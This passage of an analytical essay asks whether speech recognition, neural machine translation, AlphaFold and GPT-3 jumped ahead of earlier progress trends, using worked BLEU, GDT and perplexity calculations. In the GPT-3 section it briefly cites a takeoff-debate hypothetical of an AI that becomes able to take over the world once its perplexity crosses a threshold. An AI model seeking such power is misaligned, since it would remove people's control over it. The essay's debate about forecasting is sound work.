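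Today Switchboard is no longer the main yardstick. CodeSOTA's *Speech Recognition*, a page that tracks benchmark results, reports an error rate below 5% for OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, a freely available model from 2023, on clean recordings of people reading aloud. It reports error rates two to three times higher on noisy, accented or multilingual speech. Commercial services such as Deepgram's Nova-3, released in 2025, compete mainly on those harder recordings, on delays of under half a second, and on medical and legal vocabulary. These figures come from a secondary source and the rankings change often, but they suggest that in 2025 and 2026 programs can transcribe clear English speech almost perfectly but still do much worse with background noise.

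### Back to the pace of the 1990s

The record error rate on Switchboard fell from about 14% in 2011 to 5.1% in 2017, or 15.5% a year, compared with 15.9% a year between 1993 and 2002. Deep learning therefore seems to have ended a decade of slow progress and restored the earlier pace without exceeding it. If the 1993 to 2002 trend had continued, the error rate would have been about 3.5% by 2011, lower than any published since.

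The successive records don't contain an obvious leap either. The largest published step, IBM's 23% cut in 2015, is about the size of the cuts that Cambridge made in 1998 and IBM made in 2004 with GMMs. There may have been a larger one between 2011 and 2014, when few figures are available. On this evidence, progress in speech recognition sped up, as it did on ImageNet after AlexNet. The change is clearer in speech recognition because the old trend has more than two data points. The size of the speedup depends on how slow progress was in the 2000s, and nobody was running the test in the second half of that decade.

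## Neural machine translation

Machine translation, like image recognition, has a yearly contest, WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006 and is now a conference. Each year, every team translates the same new texts and people judge the results. For most of WMT's first decade, the judges only ranked that year's entries against one another, so the rankings didn't show how much better the winner was than the previous year's. To follow progress over time, researchers relied mostly on an automatic score called BLEU.

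### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU measures how much a program's translation overlaps with a human translation of the same text. It uses the share of the program's words that also appear in the human version, and the same share for runs of two, three and four words. If these shares are p1 to p4, the score is

BLEU = 100 × brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 if the program's translation is at least as long as the human one, and e^(1 − human length ÷ program length) if it is shorter. Without this penalty, a program could score well by leaving out difficult words.

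If a human translates a sentence as "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday" and a program translates it as "The committee turned down the proposal on Monday", six of the program's eight words match, as do four of its seven two-word sequences, two of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. The program's BLEU score is 41, although nothing is wrong with its translation. Researchers normally pool the counts over a few thousand sentences, which evens out some of the chance variation, but a good program still scores far below 100.

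BLEU scores also depend on how they are calculated. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) rescored the best English-to-French entry from WMT 2014 with a widely used script and got 37.0, while the contest's website gave 35.8 for the same translations. This 1.2-point difference is larger than some of the advances reported later.

A higher BLEU score doesn't always mean a better translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports that extra training aimed directly at BLEU raised the program's score from 40.35 to 41.16. People who rated 500 of its translations from 0 to 6 gave the original version 4.46 on average and the retrained one 4.44. Google left the extra training out of the version it tested for its public product.

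### Phrase-based translation before 2014

The best translation programs of the 2000s and early 2010s were *phrase-based*. They used millions of sentences paired with their translations to learn which short phrases tend to correspond across the two languages, and how often. To translate a new sentence, the program split it into phrases, tried many translations and orderings of them, and chose the combination with the best total score. Part of the score came from a language model of the target language, like those in speech recognisers. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) reports that WMT 2014 provided well over a billion words of paired text for English to French.

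The best evidence on how fast these programs were improving comes from human ratings. In 2014 Yvette Graham and colleagues at the University of Melbourne had people rate leading WMT systems from 2007 and 2012 on a scale from 0 to 100. Across seven European language pairs, the later systems averaged about 10 points higher, or about 2 points a year.

The trend in BLEU scores is much less clear. In NIST's translation tests, the top score for Chinese to English rose from about 30 in 2008 to about 32 in 2012, or half a point a year. The top score for Arabic to English fell from about 48 to about 40 over the same period. Translation programs can hardly have got that much worse in four years, so the change in the test must have outweighed any progress.

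### The first neural systems

Neural networks were first used in translation as parts of phrase-based programs. In one 2014 experiment, a network that scored pairs of phrases raised a phrase-based program's BLEU score on the WMT 2014 English-to-French test from 33.3 to about 34.5. Later that year, Sutskever and colleagues at Google replaced the whole phrase-based program with a neural network.

Sutskever and colleagues used two LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. The first LSTM read the English sentence and turned it into a list of 8,000 numbers. The second produced the French translation word by word, starting from that list. At each step the program kept the few most probable partial translations and extended them. They found that reversing the order of the English words raised the BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because it put the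 first words of the two sentences close together, which made the link between them easier to learn.

Combining five such networks gave 34.81 points, the first time a purely neural program had clearly beaten a phrase-based one on a large translation task. But the phrase-based program, which scored 33.3, was a standard toolkit called Moses with its default settings. The record, held by the best WMT entry, was 37.0, which was 2.2 points above the neural program. As in speech recognition, the network compared much better with a simple baseline than with the best existing system. Using the networks to choose among 1,000 candidate translations from Moses gave 36.5, just below the record.

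A list of 8,000 numbers is the same size for a sentence of five words as for one of fifty. Also in September 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published a way around this limit called *attention*, which lets the network consult every word of the original sentence again for each word it produces. A small network gives each original word a score s, and the weight of that word is

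e^s ÷ (sum of e^s over all the original words)

If the three words in a sentence have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each. The network then uses the weighted average of what it has stored about the three words. Bahdanau's program scored only 28.45 on the English-to-French test, but attention became a standard part of later systems.

By the end of 2014, a deeper neural system from Google that could copy rare words from the original had scored 37.5, half a point above the best phrase-based program. In the 2016 contest, where people judged the entries, neural systems from the University of Edinburgh came first or joint first in most of the language directions they entered.

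### Years ahead of trend in the laboratory

Researchers kept using the WMT 2014 test after the contest had moved to newer ones, so scores from different years can be compared. The table shows the best English-to-French results that Wu and colleagues list, and uses half a point a year, the rate from NIST's Chinese tests, as the earlier rate of progress.

| Record | Date | BLEU | Gain | Years ahead of trend |
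| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best phrase-based entry | June 2014 | 37.0 | | |
| Google's deeper LSTMs | October 2014 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Baidu's Deep-Att | June 2016 | 40.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Google's 2016 system | September 2016 | 41.16 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| All three steps | | | 4.16 | 6.1 |

None of the steps is close to ten years ahead of trend. But the old rate is little more than a guess, since it comes from a different language pair and from tests that changed. If it were one point a year, the whole run would be 1.9 years ahead. If it were a quarter of a point, the run would be 14.4 years ahead, and Deep-Att alone would be 9.9 years ahead.

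Human ratings give a smaller figure, which is probably better because they don't depend on overlap with a single human translation. Google's raters gave the best phrase-based entry an average of 3.87 out of 6 and Google's neural system 4.46. That gain equals about 10 points on a scale of 100, or five years of progress at the pace that Graham's team found. A little over two years had passed, so the neural system was between two and three years ahead of that pace. The conversion is rough because the two groups of raters worked from different instructions, but the error seems unlikely to be large enough to make the result a substantial discontinuity.

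### Google's switch in 2016

By the time neural programs held the laboratory record, most machine translation users had never tried one. Google Translate still ran on a phrase-based system. Wu and colleagues write that neural programs had stayed out of products because they were slow to train and run, handled rare words badly and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated.

Google's engineers worked on three weaknesses of neural translation. They split rare words into common fragments, so that the program could build a word it had never seen. They added a penalty for translations that failed to cover the whole sentence. They used less precise arithmetic and Google's own AI chips to make the program faster. The program had eight LSTM layers in its encoder and eight in its decoder, joined by attention. Google's collections of translated text were also 100 to 1,000 times larger than the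 WMT collections used for academic systems.

Google began switching to neural machine translation in September 2016 with Chinese to English, and in November it extended the new system to translation between English and eight languages. It reported that the system cut translation errors by an average of 60%, a figure based on ratings rather than a count of errors. People rated 500 sentences per language pair from 0 to 6, and Google's percentages are the share of the gap in ratings between the old system and a human translator that the new system closed.

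| Languages | Old system | New system | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to a perfect 6 closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
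| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

The new system closed about a third of the gap between the old system's score and a perfect score. That is still a large improvement for a single release, but human translators averaged only about 5.2, so the share of the gap closed depends heavily on whether the comparison is with a perfect score or a human one. The sentences were also short and taken out of context, which makes it easier for a program's translations to look almost as good as a human's.

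The average gain was 0.44 points out of 6, or a little over 7 out of 100. At 2 points a year, that is almost four years of progress. If Google kept improving the old system until the switch, there is no waiting time to subtract, and the product was nearly four years ahead of its trend. When Google announced the November release, it made a bigger claim, that Translate had improved more in one step than in the previous ten years. That would put the jump at about ten years, the threshold for a substantial discontinuity, but Google published no yearly measurements to check this against.

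Neural translation passed the old method by half a point in research results in 2014 and improved over the next two years. Users received those two years of progress, along with the benefit of Google's data, in one release. The product therefore jumped further ahead of its trend than the research results did, although the underlying progress was much the same. A company that holds back research can create such a jump even if nothing sudden happened in the laboratory.

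### The Transformer

In June 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, a network that drops the word-by-word memory of LSTMs. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) describes the design as built on self-attention, in which each word of a sentence draws directly on the others. Training is much faster because the computer can process all the words of a training sentence at once. Large language models such as GPT-3 later used the same design.

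The Transformer scored 28.4 on the WMT 2014 English-to-German test, 2.1 points more than Google's 2016 system. That put it about three and a half years ahead of the old rate of half a point a year. But the record on this test had already risen from 20.7 for a strong phrase-based program in 2014 to 26.3 in 2016, or about 2.5 points a year, and the Transformer's score was almost exactly on that newer trend. Translation thus looks like ImageNet after AlexNet, with progress speeding up before its most famous result.

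### Large language models in the contest

General-purpose language models have since overtaken most programs built specifically for translation. In WMT's 2024 human evaluation, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group for most language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs a year later. In 10 of those 14, it did at least as well as the human translation.

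Human translations made the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had one. WMT's translators are professionals, but their work doesn't get the editing a published book would, and the raters may have preferred another style. The results vary widely by language. Gemini beat the human translation from English to Russian by 83.4 points to 70.5, while the human translation from English to Icelandic won by 87.5 to 77.6. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the best system scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6, but the raters barely agreed with one another, so those scores are weak evidence of the quality of either translation.

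Automatic scores are still misleading. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in WMT's automatic ranking for all but one of the 2025 language pairs, but human judges ranked it well below the best systems. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this happened because its developers had used similar automatic scores in training, much as Google had once trained on BLEU. WMT planned to have people judge every entry in its 2026 contest instead of using automatic scores to drop the weaker ones (WMT 2026).

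Early accounts of the 2026 results again rank language models at the top. LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026), a secondary source, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the best average rank among the models it lists from the human evaluation. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the developers of Cohere's translation model, describes an older WMT-based test as mostly "solved" and the 2026 test as considerably harder. WMT has deliberately made its tests harder since 2025, so scores from 2026 can't be put on the same trend line as scores from 2014.

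## AlphaFold and protein structure prediction

For roughly ten years before 2012, predictions of the hardest protein structures barely improved. Progress had already resumed by the time DeepMind's program AlphaFold appeared in 2018. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, from its gene. Finding the shape in a laboratory is slow and expensive, and sometimes fails, so researchers have tried for half a century to compute it from the sequence.

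### A blind contest and its score

In the early 1990s several groups reported good predictions, but some of these were of structures that were already known. In response, John Moult and his colleagues started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) in 1994, a contest held every two years. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures have not yet been released and have about three weeks to submit predictions. Assessors then compare these with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest's history from the point of view of assessors at CASP14, the 2020 round.

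The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one as closely as it can and measures how far each amino acid is from its true position:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

where P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 50, 70, 85 and 95, the score is 75. Lupas and colleagues give a rough key. A score of about 20 is largely random, about 50 means that the overall shape is right, and about 70 means that the local details are mostly right too. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a structure built from experimental data.

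CASP's targets vary in difficulty. If a protein resembles one with a known structure, a program can use that structure as a template. The hardest class, *free modelling*, consists of proteins with no detectable resemblance to any known structure.

### Ten flat years, then a rise

In 1994 the free-modelling predictions were essentially random. Two years later they were slightly better, and one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Until 2002, better methods for finding a protein's distant relatives improved predictions, mainly for targets of medium difficulty. Progress then largely stopped.

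AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) charts the best team's median free-modelling score from 2006 to 2020 but doesn't print the values, so Our World in Data (2022) recovered them by measuring the chart with software. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in the 2018 contest, describes the best team's curve as basically flat for about ten years before 2012. It rose a little in 2014 and a lot in 2016.

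The rise came from a method that infers a protein's structure from the evolution of related proteins. Related proteins in different species have similar shapes but slightly different sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. A program can line up thousands of related sequences, find positions that change together, and infer that they are close in space. Early versions worked poorly because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also change together, even when they don't touch. From around 2010, researchers modeled all the pairs at once, which separated direct links from indirect ones.

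Deep networks then made contact prediction much more reliable. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that in CASP's separate test of contact prediction, 26.7% of the best entry's most confident long-range contacts were correct in 2014, compared with 74.4% in 2018.

### AlphaFold in 2018

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and won. According to AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020), the best score on the hardest targets was around 40 in 2016 and under 60 for AlphaFold in 2018.

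AlphaFold's network predicted a probability for each range of distances between every pair of amino acids, instead of a single best guess. The program turned these probabilities into an energy that was low when the distances were likely, then adjusted the chain step by step until the energy stopped falling. Jinbo Xu's academic group had independently begun to predict distances but kept only the most likely one for each pair. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's gain came from simple ideas like these and half from engineering the network.

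He called the result "two CASPs in one", or more precisely 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. The second-best team improved by almost exactly the average gain, so AlphaFold was a little less than one contest ahead of the trend. It also produced the best prediction for only about a third of the targets, so Lupas and colleagues call its performance "more incremental than transformational".

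### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

AlphaFold 2 was a new program. The 2018 network was trained to predict distances, and a separate procedure built the structure. AlphaFold 2 used a single network to go from the related sequences to the finished structure, so training could adjust every part of it to improve the final shape. The network used attention, the technique from machine translation, to determine how much weight to give each related sequence, and it revised its representation of the protein over many rounds.

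AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones. The organisers at first suspected cheating. As a test, Lupas's group offered a protein from a heat-loving microbe. The group had experimental data on the protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, the group solved it easily.

AlphaFold 2's lead over the other teams was far bigger than AlphaFold's had been in 2018. On the hardest targets AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80, while the best models from other teams scored below 60, about where AlphaFold had been two years earlier. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the programs by TM-score, another measure of how well two structures match, where 1 is a perfect match. On the free-modelling targets AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84, and the next team, David Baker's group at the University of Washington,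 averaged 0.61. On the easiest targets the averages were closer, at 0.95 and 0.84.

### Years ahead of trend

The calculations in the table use scores on the hardest targets of 40 for 2016, 60 for AlphaFold and 87 for AlphaFold 2, and subtract the two years between contests.

| Baseline | Past rate, points a year | AlphaFold (2018), years ahead | AlphaFold 2 (2020), years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
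| Flat decade, supposing it gained 2 points | 0.2 | 98 | 133 |
| 1994 to 2016 | 0.9 | 20 | 28 |
| 2012 to 2016 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10 | 0 | 0.7 |

The first row is an illustration, because a flat trend has a rate of zero, so any gain would equal infinitely many years of progress. The second assumes that the random predictions of 1994 scored about 20. The third uses AlQuraishi's ratio of 1.8, and the fourth uses his remark that the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold's. The last two rates are approximate because he used averages and the table's scores are medians. He also warned that the difficulty of the free-modelling targets varies between contests.

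AlphaFold 2 was therefore either more than a century early or less than a year early, depending on where the trend starts. The later baselines seem more reasonable to me than the flat decade, because by 2018 researchers in the field could see that the new methods worked. AlQuraishi wrote in his post at the time that if the trend continued, average scores would reach about 85 in two more contests, in 2022, though he saw no real reason to believe that it would without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 reached that score in one contest, about two years ahead of his extrapolation.

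With the flat baseline, the first sudden leap was the academic one of 2016, which, as AlQuraishi points out, made few if any headlines. Keeping the old rate until there are two surprising results in a row also leads to an odd conclusion. The surprises would be the 2016 and 2018 contests, so the first AlphaFold would count as a substantial discontinuity, 20 years ahead of the 1994 to 2016 trend, while AlphaFold 2 would be judged against the new, faster trend and look nearly ordinary.

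Judging by scores over all targets, AlphaFold 2 seems to have made up for an earlier slowdown. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, a secondary source, gives the best overall median score as 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, a gain of 1.6 points a year. At that pace, the score would have reached about 89 in 2020, which puts AlphaFold 2's 92.4 two years ahead of the trend. The comparison is rough because the mix of easy and hard targets has changed since the 1990s.

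### A score that can't go past 100

A team that starts at 60 points out of 100 can gain at most 40. That is about seven years of progress at the 2012 to 2016 rate, so even a perfect program in 2020 would have been only five years ahead of trend, too few to count as a substantial discontinuity.

One way around the problem is to measure the shortfall from 100 on a logarithmic scale, like an error rate. On the hardest targets, the shortfall was 60 points in 2016, 40 in 2018 and 13 in 2020, so AlphaFold cut it by a third and AlphaFold 2 by two thirds. At AlphaFold's pace, the second cut would have taken five and a half years instead of two. That puts AlphaFold 2 3.5 years ahead, compared with 0.7 years when progress is measured in points. Against the 1994 to 2016 trend, its lead is 84 years on the logarithmic scale and 28 years in points. If the real limit is 95, where predictions match experiments,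 the shortfall in 2020 was only 8 points and AlphaFold 2's advance looks even more sudden.

The limit also flattens the trend afterwards. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), written by CASP's organisers, reports that scores for single proteins rose slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024. The organisers attribute this to uncertainty in the experimental structures, which limits how closely any prediction can agree with them.

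### How quickly others caught up

At the 2012 to 2016 pace, the other teams would have needed about five years from 2020 to reach 87 points by themselves, but DeepMind explained its method, so they could build on it. In July 2021 Baker's group published RoseTTAFold, which borrowed ideas from AlphaFold 2 and came much closer to its accuracy than earlier programs had. DeepMind published its paper and code at the same time. AlQuraishi co-founded OpenFold that year to rebuild AlphaFold with open training data and code, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* recounts. Drug companies helped fund it because they didn't want to depend on Google.

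By the 2022 contest, programs like AlphaFold 2 were widely used. The big gain that year was in predicting complexes, in which several proteins bind together. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* reports that teams got the overall fold and interface right for 90% of complexes, up from 31% in 2020, largely by building DeepMind's program for complexes into theirs. So rivals took about two years to catch up, and did so mostly by using AlphaFold.

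The gap was shorter for AlphaFold 3, which was released in 2024 and also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. DeepMind at first kept the model's weights private, but a version of RoseTTAFold with similar abilities had come out a few months earlier, and the Boltz and Chai models followed soon after, according to *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*.

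The Yang laboratory had the best entry for individual proteins in CASP16, the 2024 contest. It scored slightly higher than DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 server, mainly because it had fewer bad failures, and it too relied on AlphaFold. AlphaFold 3 was only a small improvement on AlphaFold 2. On twelve single-chain proteins, *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* found average scores of 82.5 for AlphaFold 2 and 83.0 to 83.8 for AlphaFold 3. For complexes, *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that AlphaFold 3 had a slight advantage, which disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a great many candidate structures.

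### Which problem AlphaFold solved

Moult closed the 2020 conference by saying that the structure prediction problem was solved for single protein chains. In 2025, CASP's organisers wrote that AlphaFold 2 had "largely solved" it. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that at least the overall fold was predicted correctly for every target in 2024.

Critics have objected that AlphaFold needs a family of related sequences rather than the protein's sequence alone, and that predicting a shape is not the same as understanding why a protein takes it. Lupas and colleagues dismiss both objections as semantics, though they don't think the whole protein folding problem is solved. A sequence also determines the path by which the protein folds, how its shape changes with conditions, and which molecules it binds, none of which AlphaFold 2 predicted. *How AI Revolutionized Protein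 Science, but Didn’t End It*, written three and a half years after the 2020 contest, comes to a similar conclusion and adds that the program had not replaced experiments.

The distinction matters for measuring the jump because GDT scores only the static shape of the backbone. AlQuraishi noted in 2018 that the field was much further from a solution on a stricter version of GDT, which halves all four distance cutoffs. He also noted that neither version is very informative about the few atoms where a protein does its chemistry.

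The 2024 results show that progress on the wider problem has been uneven. Large proteins remain harder to predict. Of the 21 targets on which nobody scored 90, only three had fewer than 500 amino acids. Complexes of antibodies and their antigens are also difficult, probably because the two partners have no shared evolutionary history to learn from. The best team did poorly on three of eight. For RNA, deep learning was no better than older methods, and almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that far fewer RNA structures than protein structures are available for training.

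The latest contest, CASP17, ended in Rome in November 2026. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Centre in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (毛 and 杨, 2026). The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best of their structures. The report relies on the supercomputing centre and gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether antibodies or RNA have become much easier to predict.

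Open models now compete with DeepMind's. In May 2026, the research organisation Biohub released ESMFold2 with 1.1 billion predicted structures and claimed that the model leads standard benchmarks for interactions between proteins, including antibodies (Biohub 2026). HWSW's *Leállította a Nobel-díjat nyert AlphaFold-projektet a Google Deepmind*, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepMind has disbanded the original AlphaFold team and moved the team's remaining researchers to Gemini.

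## GPT-3 and the question of emergent abilities

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. To write, it picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (February 2019) and GPT-3 (May 2020) are built on the Transformer, a network Google introduced for translation. OpenAI trained them only to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, but they could also do other tasks. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reported that GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline programs at answering questions about a passage, without using the 127,000 training examples that came with the test.

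### Perplexity

The usual measure of a language model is its *perplexity*, which shows how uncertain it is about the next word in a text it has not seen:

perplexity = 2^(average of log2(1 ÷ p))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Suppose that the model gave the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The logarithms are 1, 2, 2 and 3, their average is 2, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better.

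Training reduces the average in the exponent, which researchers call the *loss*. Halving the perplexity always lowers the loss by one bit, so if the loss falls steadily, perplexity falls by the same percentage every year. A logarithmic scale is therefore the natural one for perplexity, as it was for error rates.

### The Penn Treebank record

The Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, is the test with the longest record of results. According to NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, the standard version has 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing, all in lower case, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on penn treebank word*, a list of published results, starts in September 2014 with a perplexity of 78.4. The best perplexity then fell about 12% a year, to 46.5 by September 2018.

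The table measures the next three records against that rate.

| Record | Date | Perplexity | Years ahead (logarithm) | Years ahead (raw perplexity) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best earlier network | September 2018 | 46.5 | | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 35.8 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| BERT-Large-CAS | April 2019 | 31.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 20.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| All three steps | | | 4.6 | 1.6 |

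None of the steps is close to ten years ahead. The calculation leaves out one entry, a perplexity of 46.3 listed under August 2017. The program with that score builds on a network listed under November 2017, so its developers probably added the score later.

Matthew Barnett, in the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer's*, reached a similar result by plotting the same test. He called GPT-3 a discontinuity, "but not a very shocking one", since ordinary progress would have taken about one or two more years to get there. Both ends of his range can be reproduced by measuring from the April 2019 record. GPT-3 is 2.2 years ahead of trend at the rate of progress up to September 2018, but one year ahead if the rate also includes GPT-2 and BERT-Large-CAS. AI Impacts' rule would start a new trend after those two surprises. GPT-3 was about half a year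 late on that trend, but two points two months apart are too little data for a reliable trend.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of model. The models that held the record up to 2018 were trained on the test's own small training set, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on enormous collections of other text and then tested without any training on that set. Models trained only on the small set hardly improved after 2018. The best one listed by NLP-progress reached a perplexity of 42.9 in 2022, more than twice GPT-3's. The record therefore fell after 2018 mainly because companies began to use far more text and far bigger networks, and it would probably have stalled otherwise.

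GPT-2 did worse than an older network on the One Billion Word benchmark, which provides about 829 million words of news text with the sentences shuffled. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 42.2, according to OpenCodePapers' *language modelling on one billion word*, while a network from February 2016 had already reached 30.0. Shuffling probably hurt GPT-2 because it removes the earlier sentences that a model could use to predict the next word. The specialised networks also had plenty of text to learn from.

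Researchers have since stopped using the Penn Treebank to track the best models, and now follow general progress mostly with collections of harder tasks. GPT-3 still has the lowest perplexity on OpenCodePapers' Penn Treebank list, and the three later entries all score above 47.

### Why more computing power was expected to help

By 2020 OpenAI's researchers knew that the loss of a language model falls in a regular way as the computing power used to train it grows:

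loss = a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation and a and b are constants. This is a *scaling law*. If b is 0.05, for example, a hundred times as much computation multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79, and the next hundredfold increase multiplies it by 0.79 again. The gains per unit of computation shrink, but they are predictable. If companies increase their computation by a constant factor each year, the loss falls by a constant percentage each year.

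Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested the law by training eight models with 125 million to 175 billion weights, the largest being GPT-3. The law held for another two orders of magnitude of computation, with at most a slight departure. The improvement also extended beyond the kind of text that the models had trained on. *The Pile* (2021) tested the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families on a large new collection of text and again found a clear scaling law without diminishing returns.

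This suggests another reason to doubt that GPT-3 broke the trend. If results improve with spending along a known curve, a jump in results has to come from a jump in spending. People who made this argument in the debate about AI takeoff thought that spending on GPT-3 was roughly in line with earlier spending, though it might have jumped in 2018 or 2019.

The largest language model had 1.5 billion weights in February 2019 (GPT-2) and 17 billion in February 2020 (Microsoft's Turing-NLG), an elevenfold increase in a year. GPT-3 was ten times larger than Turing-NLG and came less than four months later. At the earlier pace, that increase would have taken almost a year, so GPT-3 reached its size about eight months early. Size is only a rough proxy for cost, but this fits a modest acceleration in spending better than a discontinuity.

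### What perplexity leaves out

Gwern, a writer who had long followed the scaling of neural networks, objected in a reply to Barnett that perplexity measures the wrong thing. He argued that you could not infer from the loss alone that a model at 0.80 bits per character would be useful, while one at 0.90 would be mostly useless and one at 0.95 a toy. He also argued that nobody in 2015 could have predicted that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion weights and become impressive at around a hundred billion. He thought Elo ratings were a better basis for extrapolation, because Go programs are built to win games, whereas hardly anyone cares about perplexity for its own sake.

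Gwern also suspected that the curve is smooth because it averages over hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The average can fall steadily while individual abilities arrive abruptly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the worry that gradual progress in perplexity could accompany sudden changes in what people care about. It imagines an AI whose perplexity falls by one point a year, and which is useless at 80 but able to take over the world at 79.

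Barnett replied that perplexity does track other measures, citing Google's research on a chatbot, which found a nearly linear relationship between perplexity and people's ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were. He accepted that some abilities, perhaps including arithmetic, might jump while perplexity fell smoothly, but expected such cases to be the exception. Christiano said that if perplexity didn't matter, he was willing to predict gradual progress in revenue, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky chose. But the milestones Yudkowsky considered important, such as GPT-3 becoming useful without retraining, are hard to define before they happen.

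Both sides have a point, but about different forecasts. Someone extrapolating the Penn Treebank record in September 2018 would have expected models to reach GPT-3's perplexity almost five years later than they did. Someone doing the same in April 2019 would have been only about a year late, but neither would have known what a model with a perplexity of 20 could do.

### Jumps in task scores

Brown and colleagues report that performance on most tasks improved relatively smoothly with model size, rather than in a leap. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the curve was very smooth. GPT-3 scored 71.2% on it with *few-shot* prompting, in which the researchers put a few dozen solved examples in front of each question. The previous record was 68.0%. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, compared with 44.5% for the best specialised system.

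The largest advance was on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires the whole passage. Turing-NLG had held the record with 68.0%. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples and 86.4% with them. The record before Turing-NLG's was 1.5 points lower and about five months older, which implies a rate of about 3.6 points a year. GPT-3 was therefore two years ahead of trend without examples and almost five years ahead with them, though the trend is again based on only two data points.

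GPT-3's LAMBADA result came partly from its size and partly from the examples in its prompt. A version with 2.7 billion weights, a sixth of Turing-NLG's size, also beat Turing-NLG when given examples. The examples showed that the answer had to be exactly one word, which the usual version of the test does not make clear. Giving examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, but it raised the full-size GPT-3's by 10% and was the best way to prompt large models.

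In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability *emergent* if smaller models don't have it and larger models do, which means that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In few-shot tests of such abilities, models typically score no better than guessing up to a certain size and well above guessing after that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning, few-shot translation and specialised coding tasks as examples.

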